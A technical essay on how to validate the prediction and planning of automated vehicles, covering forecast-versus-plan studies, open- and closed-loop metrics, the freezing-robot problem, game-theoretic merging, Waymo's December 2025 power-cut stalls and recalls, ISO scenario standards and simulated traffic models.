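If inaccurate forecasts were the main cause of bad plans, perfect forecasts should produce much better driving. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?*, using planners that closely integrate prediction and planning. They ran each planner with its own forecasts, with the true future movements of the other road users, and with no forecasts at all. They used two test sets. Val14 has 1,118 scenarios, most of them fairly simple, from nuPlan, a simulator built on recorded driving. interPlan has 80 harder scenarios, with jaywalkers, badly parked vehicles and lane changes in dense traffic. Scores run from 0 to 100 and combine collisions, progress, comfort and other measures. In the results below, simulated drivers reacted to the vehicle.

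| Planner | Val14: own forecasts | Val14: perfect | Val14: none | interPlan: own forecasts | interPlan: perfect | interPlan: none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTPP | 68.2 | 64.0 | 54.8 | 37.3 | 25.1 | 21.7 |
| DIPP | 77.7 | 79.0 | 56.9 | 21.3 | 12.9 | 13.1 |
| GameFormer with DIPP | 81.0 | 81.2 | 51.1 | 21.3 | 19.0 | 13.2 |
| GameFormer | 35.0 | 34.8 | 26.7 | 4.1 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

Removing the forecasts lowered every score, so the planners were using them. But perfect forecasts barely helped on Val14 and lowered every score on interPlan. The planners may have learned to work with their own imperfect forecasts and so handled accurate ones badly. Distelzweig and colleagues favour another explanation, that the planners had too few good manoeuvres to choose from. They raised a simple rule-based planner's interPlan score from 41.9 to 63.7 by giving it more manoeuvres.

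With perfect forecasts, DTPP had significantly fewer collisions on interPlan even though its overall score fell by 12 points, so someone validating a vehicle might well prefer that version. Evidence from 80 scenarios is limited, especially when the simulated drivers follow a basic car-following formula. Val14 hardly tests forecasting at all, since the rule-based planner scored 92.3 on it while assuming that everyone else would keep a constant velocity.

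Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, examined the networks' internal signals instead. They trained driving models on up to about 80,000 scenes from the Waymo dataset. Some models learned by imitating human drivers and others by trial and error in simulation. The researchers then fitted a linear probe, which is a simple classifier, to each network's internal signals and tested how well it could predict where nearby vehicles would be one to four seconds later. A successful probe shows that the network holds that information in a usable form.

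Before collisions, the information about the other vehicle appeared too late. In the imitation-trained model, the signal was weak and scattered until the last second, when it concentrated near the automated vehicle. The model trained by trial and error crashed much less often but showed a similar pattern. When Jeon and colleagues removed all other vehicles from the simulation, which should have made driving easier, both models drove worse. They had apparently come to rely on other traffic in ways unrelated to avoiding it.

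In a further experiment, Jeon and colleagues altered the models' internal signals directly. In some scenes they moved the forecast of another vehicle into the automated vehicle's path, and in others they replaced a wrong forecast with the right one. The automated vehicle's plan, as read by another probe, changed in 36 of 59 scenes for the imitation model, 37 of 58 for the trial-and-error model, and 40 of 64 for a third model called SMART. This is good evidence that forecasts affect plans, but weaker evidence that correcting a forecast improves the plan, because only 34 of the 181 scenes involved a correction. The probes were also coarse, dividing the surroundings into squares 12.5 m wide.

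These results are compatible with those of Distelzweig and colleagues, because a forecast can change a plan without improving it, and a correct forecast that arrives in the last second may leave no time to act on it.

### Errors in the vehicle's own plan

Papers on "trajectory prediction" often concern the automated vehicle's own path. A network that learns by imitating human drivers outputs its plan in the same form as a forecast, and developers score it in the same way, by its distance from the path that the human took. However, a plan that differs from the human's path by 2 m may be another safe way through, whereas a forecast that puts another car 2 m from where it went is wrong.

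Zhang, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization*, found that closeness to the human path was not a sign of safety and could even go with worse results. They ran a driving model called VaVAM in a realistic simulator and compared its plans with the human path. The plans were a median of 1.2 m from the human path in runs that ended in a collision, compared with 2.0 m in completed runs. This doesn't show that imitation causes collisions, since the two groups of runs may have involved different speeds or roads.

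Part of the problem was that about 44% of the points in VaVAM's plans broke a limit on how sharply a vehicle should turn, brake or accelerate. Zhang and colleagues smoothed each plan but kept its end point, which changed the average distance from the human driver's path by only 3 cm. VaVAM's score in the simulator, which combines safety, comfort and progress, rose from 23.1 to 39.6. For another model, UniAD, smoothing moved the plans 3 cm further from the human driver's path, and the score rose from 27.8 to 37.3.

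Yadav and Meisen trained a model partly on situations that its own earlier errors had produced, with simulated traffic meant to react to it. When the model updated its path every second, this training reduced the share of runs with a collision from 2.74% to 2.00% on the nuScenes dataset, a relative cut of 27.0%. At a busy junction recorded by drone, the share fell from 10.13% to 2.08%, a relative cut of 79.5%.

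The reactive traffic seems to have contributed little to the improvement. In *Rectify, Don't Regret* (2026), Yadav, Bohn and Meisen report that the supposedly reactive cars largely copied their recorded paths, and that training with them gave no clear advantage over plain replay. The benefit came from practice at recovering from errors. An ordinary open-loop test would not have revealed it. When the model planned once and followed that plan for six seconds, both training methods gave the same final error of 7.17 m on nuScenes. When it replanned every half second, the collision rate was 3.95% with ordinary training and 3.08% with the new method. All these tests used replayed traffic, so they don't show how the model would cope with drivers who respond to it.

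### The case for keeping open-loop scores

Open-loop testing can still be useful, because it can measure things other than distance from a recorded path, which is what the poor results above concern. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published scores for planners that had undergone both open-loop and closed-loop tests. Among seven planners, distance from the human path correlated only weakly with the closed-loop driving score (the rank correlation was −0.36, where −1 would be perfect agreement because a smaller distance is better). Among eight planners, an open-loop score based on collisions, road boundaries and progress had a correlation of 0.90 with the closed-loop score.

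That is encouraging, but the sample is only eight planners, and the driving score doesn't measure safety alone because it also penalises slow driving heavily. SafeDrive had the best open-loop collision record but came fifth of the eight in closed-loop driving, which Wang, Jiang and colleagues attribute to its caution. Progress predicted the driving score better than the collision measure did, partly because every planner already scored above 97% on collisions. A developer who used this correlation to choose a planner might therefore pick one that drives less cautiously.

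Open-loop tests are also fast and repeatable, and they use the behaviour of real people. Closed-loop tests take much more computing, vary from run to run, and depend on how realistic the simulated traffic is. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends measuring both path error and closed-loop violations for planners that output a path. Open-loop scores are particularly useful for comparing versions of the same system. Wang, Jiang and colleagues cite work at Waymo in which open-loop error and closed-loop failures both fell as one family of models grew, although the relation did not carry over to different designs. When a closed-loop test ends in a collision, an open-loop test of the predictor can help show whether the forecast or the planner caused it.

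### Which measures to use

No single score covers all of these failures, so a validation needs several.

| Measure | How to obtain it | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| minADE, minFDE and miss rate, with the error of the most probable path | Recordings, sorted by situation and type of road user | Manoeuvres missing from the forecasts, and gains that come only from spreading guesses |
| Logarithmic score and calibration | Recorded conflicts, with extra attention to probabilities near the planner's threshold for braking | Dangerous futures with too little probability |
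| Warning time | Time between the first substantial probability for an action and the action itself | Correct forecasts that come too late |
| Changed decisions | The planner run once on the forecast and once on the recorded future | Forecast errors that affect the vehicle's choices |
| Collisions and progress, reported separately | Closed-loop runs with the predictor's own forecasts, perfect forecasts and none | Whether better forecasts make the vehicle safer |

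The idea behind the fourth measure goes back at least to *Rethinking Trajectory Forecasting Evaluation* (2021), which argued that a score should penalise catastrophic errors more than harmless ones. A 3 m error in the forecast for a car driving away from the vehicle may not matter, while a 1 m error for a car about to cut in can hide a collision. Several later scores weight forecast errors by their effect on the vehicle's plan. *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (2023) objects that these scores are also open-loop, so the table keeps the closed-loop runs too. Those runs still depend on a model of how people respond to the vehicle, and planning around those responses is a separate problem.

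Some warning signs appear in the forecasts alone. If minADE improves from one version to the next while the most probable path gets worse, the predictor has probably just spread its guesses more widely. A good overall average combined with poor results for vehicles that turn, brake or change lanes suggests that the predictor mostly extends current motion. A more serious sign is that actions given a 0.1% probability keep happening, or that the probability of a cut-in stays near zero until the car is already crossing the lane line. Confidence scores that jump between futures from one moment to the next are also a concern because, as Zhou and colleagues note, they can make the vehicle's plan flicker.

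Other problems appear only when the predictor is tested with the planner. If the vehicle drives equally well when its forecasts are replaced with random ones, the planner isn't using the forecasts, and a better predictor won't make the vehicle safer. If perfect forecasts lead to more collisions, the planner may have adapted to its predictor's errors, and a more accurate predictor could then make the vehicle more dangerous. The developer should therefore repeat the closed-loop tests after every change to the predictor, even when all its open-loop scores have improved.

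## Planning among people who react to the vehicle

Even with very good forecasts, a planner that treats other people's movements as fixed will sometimes find no safe way through traffic. People make room for one another, and a gap may open only because somebody has started to move into it. A planner can allow for this by modelling how others will respond, but the vehicle then depends on people responding as predicted. It may wait unnecessarily if the model is too pessimistic, or pull out in front of someone who doesn't give way if the model is too optimistic.

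### The freezing robot problem

Researchers first described the overcautious failure in small robots moving through crowds. Museums had used robots as tour guides since the 1990s, and *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes* (2017) notes that in nearly every study before 2010, the robot predicted where people would go and then planned around those predictions. Trautman and Krause pointed out in *Unfreezing the Robot* (2010) that when the surroundings become too complex for this approach, the planner rejects every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless evasive moves. They called this the "freezing robot" problem.

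Suppose two pedestrians are walking side by side, 3 m apart, towards a robot that is 1 m wide. Either of them could drift left or right, so the forecast gives each a region that spreads by 0.5 m per second on each side. In the forecast, the gap between the regions shrinks by 1 m per second, so it is too narrow for the robot after 2 s and closed after 3 s. If the robot needs 4 s to reach the pedestrians, its planner will treat the way between them as blocked. In a crowd, the regions around other people also block the ways around the pair.

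A better forecast helps in this example. If the regions spread by only 0.25 m per second, the gap 4 s ahead is 1 m, which is just enough. But in a dense crowd people may walk 0.8 m apart, and the robot would not fit between them even with a perfect forecast of where each person would have gone if the robot were absent. *Real Time Crowd Navigation From First Principles of Probability Theory*, by Trautman and Patel, illustrates this case, in which the robot gets through only because its model includes people's cooperation. Trautman and Krause concluded that individual forecasts and their uncertainty have little to do with freezing. That seems right for dense crowds, but less so for sparse ones.

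Their alternative was to predict everyone's paths together, including the robot's. The method, called interacting Gaussian processes, starts with a separate probability distribution over each person's possible paths and multiplies these by an interaction factor, ψ:

P(all paths) ∝ ψ(all paths) × P₁(path 1) × P₂(path 2) × …

The factor is close to 1 when all the paths in a combination stay apart and close to 0 when two of them nearly touch. The robot then follows its own path from a probable combination.

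A simplified calculation shows how strongly the factor ψ affects the result. Suppose each of the two pedestrians has a 20% chance of stepping aside, and the robot can pass if at least one does. Forecasting each pedestrian separately gives a 64% chance that neither steps aside, so the robot waits. If ψ is instead included, with a value of 1 when there is room and 0.01 when there isn't, the chance that somebody makes room when the robot goes forward becomes 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.64 × 0.01), or 98%. This figure comes almost entirely from the chosen value of ψ, so a developer has to check that value against how people really respond to the robot.

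In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested a robot that modelled cooperation in 488 runs through real crowds. At densities near one person per square metre, it performed about as well as a robot steered remotely by a human. A leading planner without a model of cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. A simpler reactive planner, of a type common in tour-guide robots, failed at densities above 0.55 people per square metre.

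Trautman's *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* concludes that a model of cooperation is critical in dense crowds. The experiments support this for small robots, but give less reason to expect the same cooperation on a motorway. A pedestrian can step around a slow robot quickly and at little risk, whereas a driver at 25 m/s must notice the automated vehicle, decide to make room and have enough road left to brake.

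### A merging game

A planner can use game theory to work out a driver's response from what the driver wants. Suppose an automated vehicle is near the end of a slip road, and a car is approaching in the lane the vehicle needs to join. The vehicle can merge ahead of the car or wait, and the car's driver can make room or hold speed. In each cell of the table below, the first number is the outcome's value to the automated vehicle and the second is its value to the driver. The numbers are illustrative.

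| | Driver makes room | Driver holds speed |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle merges | 10, −5 | −40, −1 |
| Vehicle waits | 0, −5 | 0, 0 |

If the vehicle merges and the driver holds speed, the vehicle has to brake hard and drop back. This driver loses little, because they expect the vehicle to brake.

A selfish driver does better by holding speed whatever the vehicle does, since −1 and 0 are both better than −5. The vehicle should therefore wait. A considerate driver, who gives both numbers equal weight, will make room if the vehicle merges (a total of 5 against −41) and hold speed if it waits. Both of these outcomes are Nash equilibria, meaning neither party can do better by changing only its own choice.

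The planner of Sadigh and colleagues (2016) makes this choice by treating the automated vehicle as the leader. It calculates the driver's best reply to each possible plan, then picks the plan with the best result for the vehicle. With the considerate driver, merging scores 10 and waiting scores 0, so the vehicle merges. In simulation, the planner produced behaviours for influencing people that nobody had programmed, such as edging backwards at a junction to encourage a human driver to go first. But a real driver may not act as the follower. If the driver also expects to lead, the vehicle merges while the driver holds speed, which is the vehicle's worst outcome in the table.

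Another difficulty is that detailed games take too long to solve more than a few seconds ahead. The planner developed by Fisac and colleagues (2019) solves a long game with a simplified model of the vehicles, then uses the result to guide a short-range planner with a more detailed model. This allows it to account for the later benefits of an overtaking manoeuvre. Others, including Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2020), developed fast ways to approximate an equilibrium among several road users. These methods don't resolve the problem of the two stable outcomes in the merging game, because the planner may settle on one while the driver acts on the other.

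Schwarting and colleagues (2019) estimated how selfish each driver was from the way that driver had been moving. They expressed selfishness as an angle, φ, and gave an outcome the value:

cos φ × (value to the driver) + sin φ × (value to the other party)

At φ = 0° the driver is entirely selfish, and at 45° the driver gives both parties equal weight. In the merging game, the driver makes room for the merging vehicle if φ is above about 4.6°. An estimate of 20° for a driver whose true angle is 60° therefore still predicts correctly that the driver will make room, but an estimate of 10° for a driver at 0° causes the vehicle to merge when it should wait. Drivers who haven't seen the vehicle will also hold speed, but the vehicle can't infer from this how selfish they are.

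### When the planner misjudges the driver

Usually the planner can only estimate the chance, r, that the approaching driver will hold speed for whatever reason. Merging then has an expected value of 10(1 − r) − 40r, or 10 − 50r. Merging is better than waiting only if r is below 20%.

Suppose the developer's data came from quiet suburbs, where 10% of drivers hold speed. The planner will calculate an average gain of 5 and merge. If 30% of drivers hold speed on a busy ring road, merging there brings an average loss of 5, and nearly one merge in three ends in hard braking. With data from the ring road, the planner would wait in the suburbs, giving up an average gain of 5 each time and holding up the traffic behind it. If the estimated and actual shares are on the same side of the 20% threshold, the error doesn't change the decision, as with the braking threshold in the section on prediction.

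A contingency plan makes a wrong estimate less harmful. The vehicle follows one course for the first second or two, then chooses a branch based on what the driver does. On the slip road it might indicate and move towards the lane line, while keeping enough distance to stop if the driver doesn't make room. At 20 m/s, with a response time of 0.5 s and braking at 4 m/s², stopping takes 60 m. The vehicle therefore has to detect the driver's response before it comes within 60 m of the end of the slip road.

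If this slower approach reduces the value of a successful merge from 10 to 8 but cuts the loss from a failed one from 40 to 5, it is better than waiting unless more than about 62% of drivers hold their speed. However, the escape works only for responses that the planner has allowed for, and a planner required to have an escape from everything another driver could conceivably do will soon freeze again.

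Self-play avoids a separate driver model. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2025) trained copies of one policy by having them drive among one another in simulation for 1.6 billion km, without any recordings of human driving. The policy did well on several established benchmarks. Varying the copies' preferences during training gave it practice with different kinds of driver. This approach has two weaknesses for validation. The copies may develop customs about who goes first that people do not share, and testers have no explicit assumptions about drivers to inspect, so they have to infer them from how the policy behaves.

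### Checking the driver model against real drivers

Planners that predict people's responses do badly if their driver model is wrong, but developers have seldom checked these models against real traffic. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021) found two common ways of testing such planners in *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*. In some studies, simulated drivers reacted to the vehicle according to a model that was often unvalidated too. In others, people controlled a car seen from above on a screen, with no sense of motion or danger.

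Siebinga and colleagues compared the driver model from a later version of Sadigh's planner with human lane changes. The model assumes that drivers maximise a weighted sum of four terms: keeping their preferred speed, staying near the middle of a lane, staying on the road and keeping away from other vehicles. Inverse reinforcement learning finds the weights that best explain what a particular driver did, and the model uses them to predict what that driver will do.

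Siebinga and colleagues extracted 5,581 lane changes to the left from drone recordings of German motorways. They left out lane changes to the right, which often happen only because German law requires drivers to use the right-hand lane when it is free. The fitting procedure failed on 2,302 of the lane changes, leaving 3,279. It usually failed because it would have rewarded drivers for departing from their preferred speed. The researchers then put each model in the same situation it had been fitted to and gave it the true future paths of the surrounding vehicles. Even with these advantages, the models often behaved quite differently from the human drivers.

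| Behaviour | Human drivers | Fitted models |
|---|---|---|
| Changed lane | 100% | 40.2% |
| Hit another vehicle | 0% | 26.7% |
| Stayed behind the vehicle ahead | 0% | 18.1% |
| Left the road | 0% | 15.0% |

Crashes and road departures together made up 41.7% of the reproductions. When the models did change lane, they also left smaller safety margins, starting on average 0.85 s behind the vehicle ahead, compared with 1.05 s for the humans.

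Many of the crashes happened because the model's safety term treats closeness as dangerous in itself. A human who overtakes moves closer to cars in the next lane, and the model can fit this manoeuvre only by giving safety a low weight, as if the driver cared little about collisions. With that weight, the model stays in its lane and runs into the vehicle ahead. More examples would not fix this, because the fault is in how the model measures danger. Siebinga and colleagues suggest measuring time to collision instead of distance.

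The experiment tested only the driver model in Sadigh's planner, so the 41.7% is not a failure rate for the planner itself. The model also planned only 0.2 s ahead, because it used five steps and the researchers set the length of each step by the video's frame rate. Overtaking a lorry could hardly bring any benefit in that time. But the experiment shows that a planner can perform well in demonstrations while its driver model is badly wrong.

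A predicted path can lie close to the recorded one and still end in a collision, so Siebinga and colleagues recommend checking first whether the model produces the same manoeuvre as the human, and then whether its timing and margins are similar. How much error is acceptable depends on the planner. A developer can test a proposed error limit by feeding the planner predictions that are wrong by that amount and checking that it still drives safely.

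### Waymo's stalled cars in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where road users must work out among themselves who goes next. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) explained that a car may also request confirmation from a remote worker that it can proceed, and then waits for the answer. Replies usually came quickly, but at about 5 p.m. the number of requests rose well above its usual level, and some cars stood at dark junctions while they waited. The company suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

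Waymo had 829 vehicles in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of a vehicle unable to proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest, someone had to retrieve it. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, put the number of retrievals at 63 or more. Waymo's total also includes stops due to heavy traffic and other drivers' behaviour, so the number caused by excessive caution is unknown. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reported that the company's cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

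*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives a better idea of the harm. It lists 42 reported incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stalled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and seven of the reports were of cars blocking public transport. The agency admits that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut, but believes its records miss many incidents because staff were busy with the emergency.

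The cars were waiting for permission and could usually continue once they had it, so this was not quite the freezing robot problem. The rule that made them wait was reasonable for one car at one broken signal. Waymo had introduced it early in its deployment and found it effective in smaller power cuts, but it caused trouble when many cars needed permission at once.

Suppose 30 remote workers can each handle two requests a minute, or 60 in total. They can keep up with 20 requests a minute from a fleet, but if a power cut raises the number to 80, the backlog initially grows by 20 every minute. A test with one car, or even fifty, would not reveal this problem. Outsiders can't do this calculation for Waymo because the company declined to tell a city hearing how many remote workers it had for each vehicle.

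Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals and a way to mark an area as having lost power. With that information, its cars make fewer requests and cross dark junctions "more decisively". This should reduce the stoppages, but the cars need new tests to check that they don't cross when they should wait.

Two Waymo recalls show what that fault can look like. In November 2026 Waymo recalled its cars because they did not always respond properly to people directing traffic by hand. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), the recall followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions before something briefly obstructed the officer. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, adds that the cars had failed to stay stopped for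 police hand signals and that the recall covered all 4,488 vehicles. Claims Journal does not connect the recall with the changes Waymo made after the power cut.

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, describes the earlier recall, which concerned cars that stopped for a school bus and then moved off while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. According to the report, Waymo designed its system to avoid holding up buses. That aim may sometimes conflict with waiting behind or beside a bus whose driver is letting children cross. In November 2026 NHTSA was investigating whether Waymo's software fix had worked, since most of the violations happened after the company had installed it.

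### Testing for freezing and unsafe assertiveness

California's definition of a stoppage is a useful starting point for measuring freezing because it lets a regulator compare companies and software versions. It covers stops of at least 120 s in which the vehicle cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo objects that sometimes only an expert reviewing the stop can tell whether the help was necessary. The threshold also excludes a vehicle that hesitates for 20 s at the end of a slip road, which is long enough to cause problems for the traffic behind it.

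Testers can find these shorter delays by recording which gaps human drivers accept at a junction and counting how many of those gaps the vehicle refuses. They can also increase the density of simulated traffic in small steps. If waiting times rise suddenly at some density, the planner is probably running out of paths it classifies as safe. Repeating the stalled runs with perfect forecasts helps find the cause. If the vehicle still doesn't move, more accurate forecasts of each road user are unlikely to help. The tester can then make the simulated drivers willing to give way and see whether the vehicle proceeds.

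Unsafe assertiveness is harder to see, because other people usually prevent the collision. A tester therefore needs to measure what those people had to do to avoid it. Suppose an automated vehicle travelling at 20 m/s merges 15 m ahead of a car travelling at 25 m/s, and then holds its speed. How hard the other driver must brake depends heavily on how soon they respond.

| Driver's response time | Gap left when braking starts | Braking needed |
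|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 10 m | 1.25 m/s² |
| 2.0 s | 5 m | 2.5 m/s² |
| 2.5 s | 2.5 m | 5 m/s² |
| 3.0 s | 0 m | Collision |

A thousand such merges among attentive drivers might produce no collisions, because each driver barely has to brake. Testers should repeat the same merges in simulation with drivers who respond late or not at all, and check whether the automated vehicle can still accelerate away or abandon the manoeuvre. Some merges will fail against a driver who never responds, so testers also need to estimate how common such drivers are. The simulated drivers should not come from the planner's own driver model, or the test will repeat any mistake in it.

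A developer can usually improve the results of one set of tests by making the other set's results worse. A larger penalty for collisions makes the planner wait more, and a lower estimate of r makes it merge more. Besides causing delay, excessive waiting can break certification rules that limit how far a vehicle may disrupt traffic, and some people will exploit a vehicle that always gives way. Testers should therefore run both sets on every software release and report the results side by side. If a new version waits half as long at slip roads but forces twice as many drivers to brake harder than 2.5 m/s², it may be waiting less only because it pushes into smaller gaps.

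## Building scenarios and simulated road users

To test for freezing and for unsafe assertiveness, a developer needs a set of traffic situations and a way to control the other road users in them. If the set leaves out a kind of conflict, the tests can't reveal whether the vehicle handles it safely. If the simulated drivers are too alert, they will avoid crashes that the vehicle's mistakes would otherwise cause.

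### From a conflict to a test

A scenario describes a sequence of events on the road and serves as a test. Developers build scenarios from conflicts they find through crash records, recordings of ordinary traffic and expert analysis.

Crash records show which conflicts people failed to resolve. *Parameterisation of lane-change scenarios from real-world data* (Karunakaran, Berrio and colleagues, 2022) cites a US study in which lane changes accounted for 7.62% of crashes between two light vehicles, or about 295,000 crashes. However, these records omit conflicts that someone averted, and they often contain little about how the vehicles moved before impact.

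Traffic recordings show how road users move but contain hardly any crashes. In *The ConScenD Dataset*, Tenbrock, König and colleagues (2021) searched more than 16 hours of drone video of German motorways, with about 110,000 vehicles, and extracted more than 340 cut-ins and cases of a car ahead braking. The video showed no crashes, no pedestrians and no car braking to a standstill. Drone video has the advantage that drivers don't notice the drone, whereas a test car covered in sensors may change how they drive. Experts can add events that no camera has recorded, but some of these may never happen in real traffic.

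The developer then makes each conflict more specific in steps. The general (or "functional") scenario might be "a slower car cuts in from the right". The "logical" scenario gives each parameter a range, such as a gap of 5 to 40 m and a lane change lasting 2 to 6 s. A test needs a "concrete" scenario, with one value for each parameter, such as a 12 m gap and a 3 s lane change.

After running the tests, the developer checks coverage, meaning whether the chosen values fill the ranges and whether the list of general scenarios includes what happens on the road. The developer can check the list against newly recorded conflicts that were not used to build it. If 1,000 new conflicts all fit, no more than about 0.3% of conflicts in that traffic fall outside the list, at 95% confidence, though these could include some of the most dangerous ones.

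### The two ISO standards

ISO's *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2022), or ISO 34502, sets out a procedure for scenario-based testing. The developer states what the tests must show, defines the relevant range of scenarios and looks for factors that raise the risk of harm. The developer then derives test scenarios, assigns each one to simulation, a track or the road, runs them, and evaluates the results together. The standard applies only to motorways and similar roads, so the developer of a city robotaxi would have to adapt it.

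Its definition of a hazardous scenario is useful for testing interaction. A scenario is hazardous if harm occurs "unless prevented by an entity other than the ADS". If an automated vehicle pulls out in front of a car and the other driver brakes just in time, the scenario counts as hazardous even though there was no collision.

ISO 34502 is used alongside ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), or ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken. For example, every sensor and computer may work as designed, but the design may not allow for drivers who cut in without signalling. ISO 21448 divides scenarios into four areas, shown here with illustrative examples.

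| | Known to the developer | Unknown to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Not hazardous | A cut-in with a 40 m gap, which the vehicle handles well | A harmless manoeuvre that nobody has listed |
| Hazardous | A cut-in from behind a lorry, which the vehicle detects too late | A combination of events that nobody has thought of and that causes a crash |

Developers can reduce known hazards by improving the design or restricting where the vehicle drives. They have to search for unknown hazards, and ISO 34502 suggests doing this by varying known hazardous scenarios and generating random tests within set constraints. These methods can uncover unexpected combinations of the quantities in the simulation, but not the effect of something the simulation leaves out.

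ISO 21448 covers foreseeable misuse, including by other road users. It excludes cybersecurity threats and deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use. A second edition was at the working-draft stage in July 2026.

### Too many combinations

Eight parameters with ten values each give 100 million combinations. If each scenario lasts 20 s, a thousand computers simulating at ten times real speed could run them all in a little over two days. That may be practical for one general scenario, but a ninth parameter raises the time to 23 days. Karunakaran and colleagues use 19 parameters to describe a single lane change. Three of these are lane numbers, and trying the other 16 at ten values each would take more than 600,000 years on the same computers. Many of the combinations are physically impossible, because speed, distance and time depend on one another, but far too many would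 remain to simulate.

Ten values may also be too few. Ten evenly spaced gaps from 5 to 40 m differ in steps of almost 4 m, and the vehicle might fail only at a gap size between two of them.

Developers concentrate their tests on dangerous scenarios and then correct for how rare these are in traffic, a method called importance sampling. Suppose 0.1% of cut-ins leave a gap shorter than half a second. Ten thousand tests drawn at random would include only about ten of these. The developer can instead run 5,000 tests with such gaps. If 50 end in a collision, the collision rate for short gaps is 1%. Short-gap collisions then occur in 1% of 0.1% of all cut-ins, or one in 100,000. This estimate depends on the accuracy of the 0.1% figure, which has to come from traffic data.

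### How simplifying a scenario changes the verdict

Describing each scenario with fewer parameters also reduces the number of combinations, but it can change whether a vehicle passes the test. De Gelder and Op den Camp (2024), in *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*, measured this effect in the three types of scenario that UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, uses to compare a system with a skilled human driver. These are a cut-in, a cut-out (in which the car ahead leaves the lane and reveals another one) and braking by the car ahead.

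Another study used the same drone recordings as Tenbrock and colleagues and replaced one driver in each case with a mathematical driver model. The surrounding vehicles moved either as recorded or in a simplified way. Nobody had crashed in the recordings, so the researchers ran each case with ten different starting gaps, from 2 s down to 0.2 s. This produced 3,620 cut-in, 8,190 cut-out and 4,820 braking simulations for each of four driver models. The researchers counted failures in three ways: a collision, less than 1 s to a collision, or a need to brake almost as hard as possible.

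The researchers then checked whether the simplified scenarios produced failures in the same cases as the recorded motion. Suppose the recorded motion leads to 100 failures and the simplified version to 80, of which 60 are the same. The recall is 60%, because the simplified version reproduced 60 of the 100 failures, and the precision is 75%, because 60 of its 80 failures also occurred with the recorded motion. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75), or 0.67.

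For cut-ins, a version similar to the regulation's assumes the other car keeps a constant forward speed. Adding the car's average acceleration brought the results closer to those from the recorded motion. Treating the lane change as instantaneous generally made the results worse, because the driver model had less time to react and failed tests it would otherwise have passed.

The errors in the cut-out tests could be more dangerous. When de Gelder and Op den Camp combined an instantaneous lane change with constant speeds, the simplified tests missed most of the failures of the two most cautious driver models, so the F1 score for these models fell almost to zero. These models rarely failed (21 and 23 collisions in 8,190 simulations), so the score depended on a small number of cases.

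Simplified braking tests also missed many failures. In the regulation's version, the car ahead slows at a constant rate, which can hide a collision. For example, a driver who brakes at 4 m/s² for two seconds and then at 1 m/s² for two more slows from 30 to 20 m/s over 94 m. Steady braking at the average rate of 2.5 m/s² gives the same change of speed in the same time, but over 100 m, so the car behind has 6 m more room in the simplified test.

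A statistical method that describes each movement as a mixture of a few typical shapes did better. Using five numbers per movement gave the best results in every braking test, and four or five were generally best for cut-ins, but even five seemed too few for cut-outs with the cautious driver models. No single simplification suited every test. De Gelder and Op den Camp recommend that the regulation require manufacturers to justify the simplification they use, and also see value in still running some recordings unsimplified. For safety, recall matters more than precision, since a missed failure is usually worse than a false alarm.

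The other cars in the study followed their paths even when the starting gap was only 0.2 s, and some drove into the side of the vehicle under test. A real driver would probably not have changed lane into that gap. This weakness, which is common in scenario testing, matters little when comparing two descriptions of the same movement, but it makes the collision count a poor guide to real traffic.

### Four ways to move the other road users

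In the merge from the previous section, an automated vehicle travelling at 20 m/s joins a motorway 15 m ahead of a car travelling at 25 m/s. The result depends heavily on what controls the other car.

If the other car replays a recording in which it held its speed, it hits the automated vehicle after 3 s. Replay can also make merging too easy. Yadav and Meisen point out that a vehicle trained on replayed traffic can learn to wait for a gap that the recording guarantees, instead of negotiating for one.

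Simple rules make the other car react. One of the most common is the Intelligent Driver Model, which calculates a car's acceleration from its speed v, the gap s to the vehicle ahead, and the speed Δv at which the gap is closing:

acceleration = a · [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/s)²], where s* = s₀ + v·T + v·Δv / (2√(a·b))

Here v₀ is the driver's preferred speed, s₀ the gap when stationary, T the preferred following time, a the strongest acceleration and b a comfortable rate of braking. The car accelerates on an open road and brakes when the gap is shorter than s*. With typical values (v₀ = 30 m/s, s₀ = 2 m, T = 1.5 s, a = 1.5 m/s² and b = 2 m/s²), the modelled car brakes at 37 m/s² in response to the merge, more than three times what a car on ordinary tyres can achieve.

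Capping the braking at 8 m/s² makes the figure plausible, but the basic model still has no reaction time. The car brakes at once and can match the vehicle's speed with more than 13 m to spare, whereas a real driver who took 3 s to respond would hit the vehicle. Such traffic can therefore make a planner that pushes into small gaps look safe.

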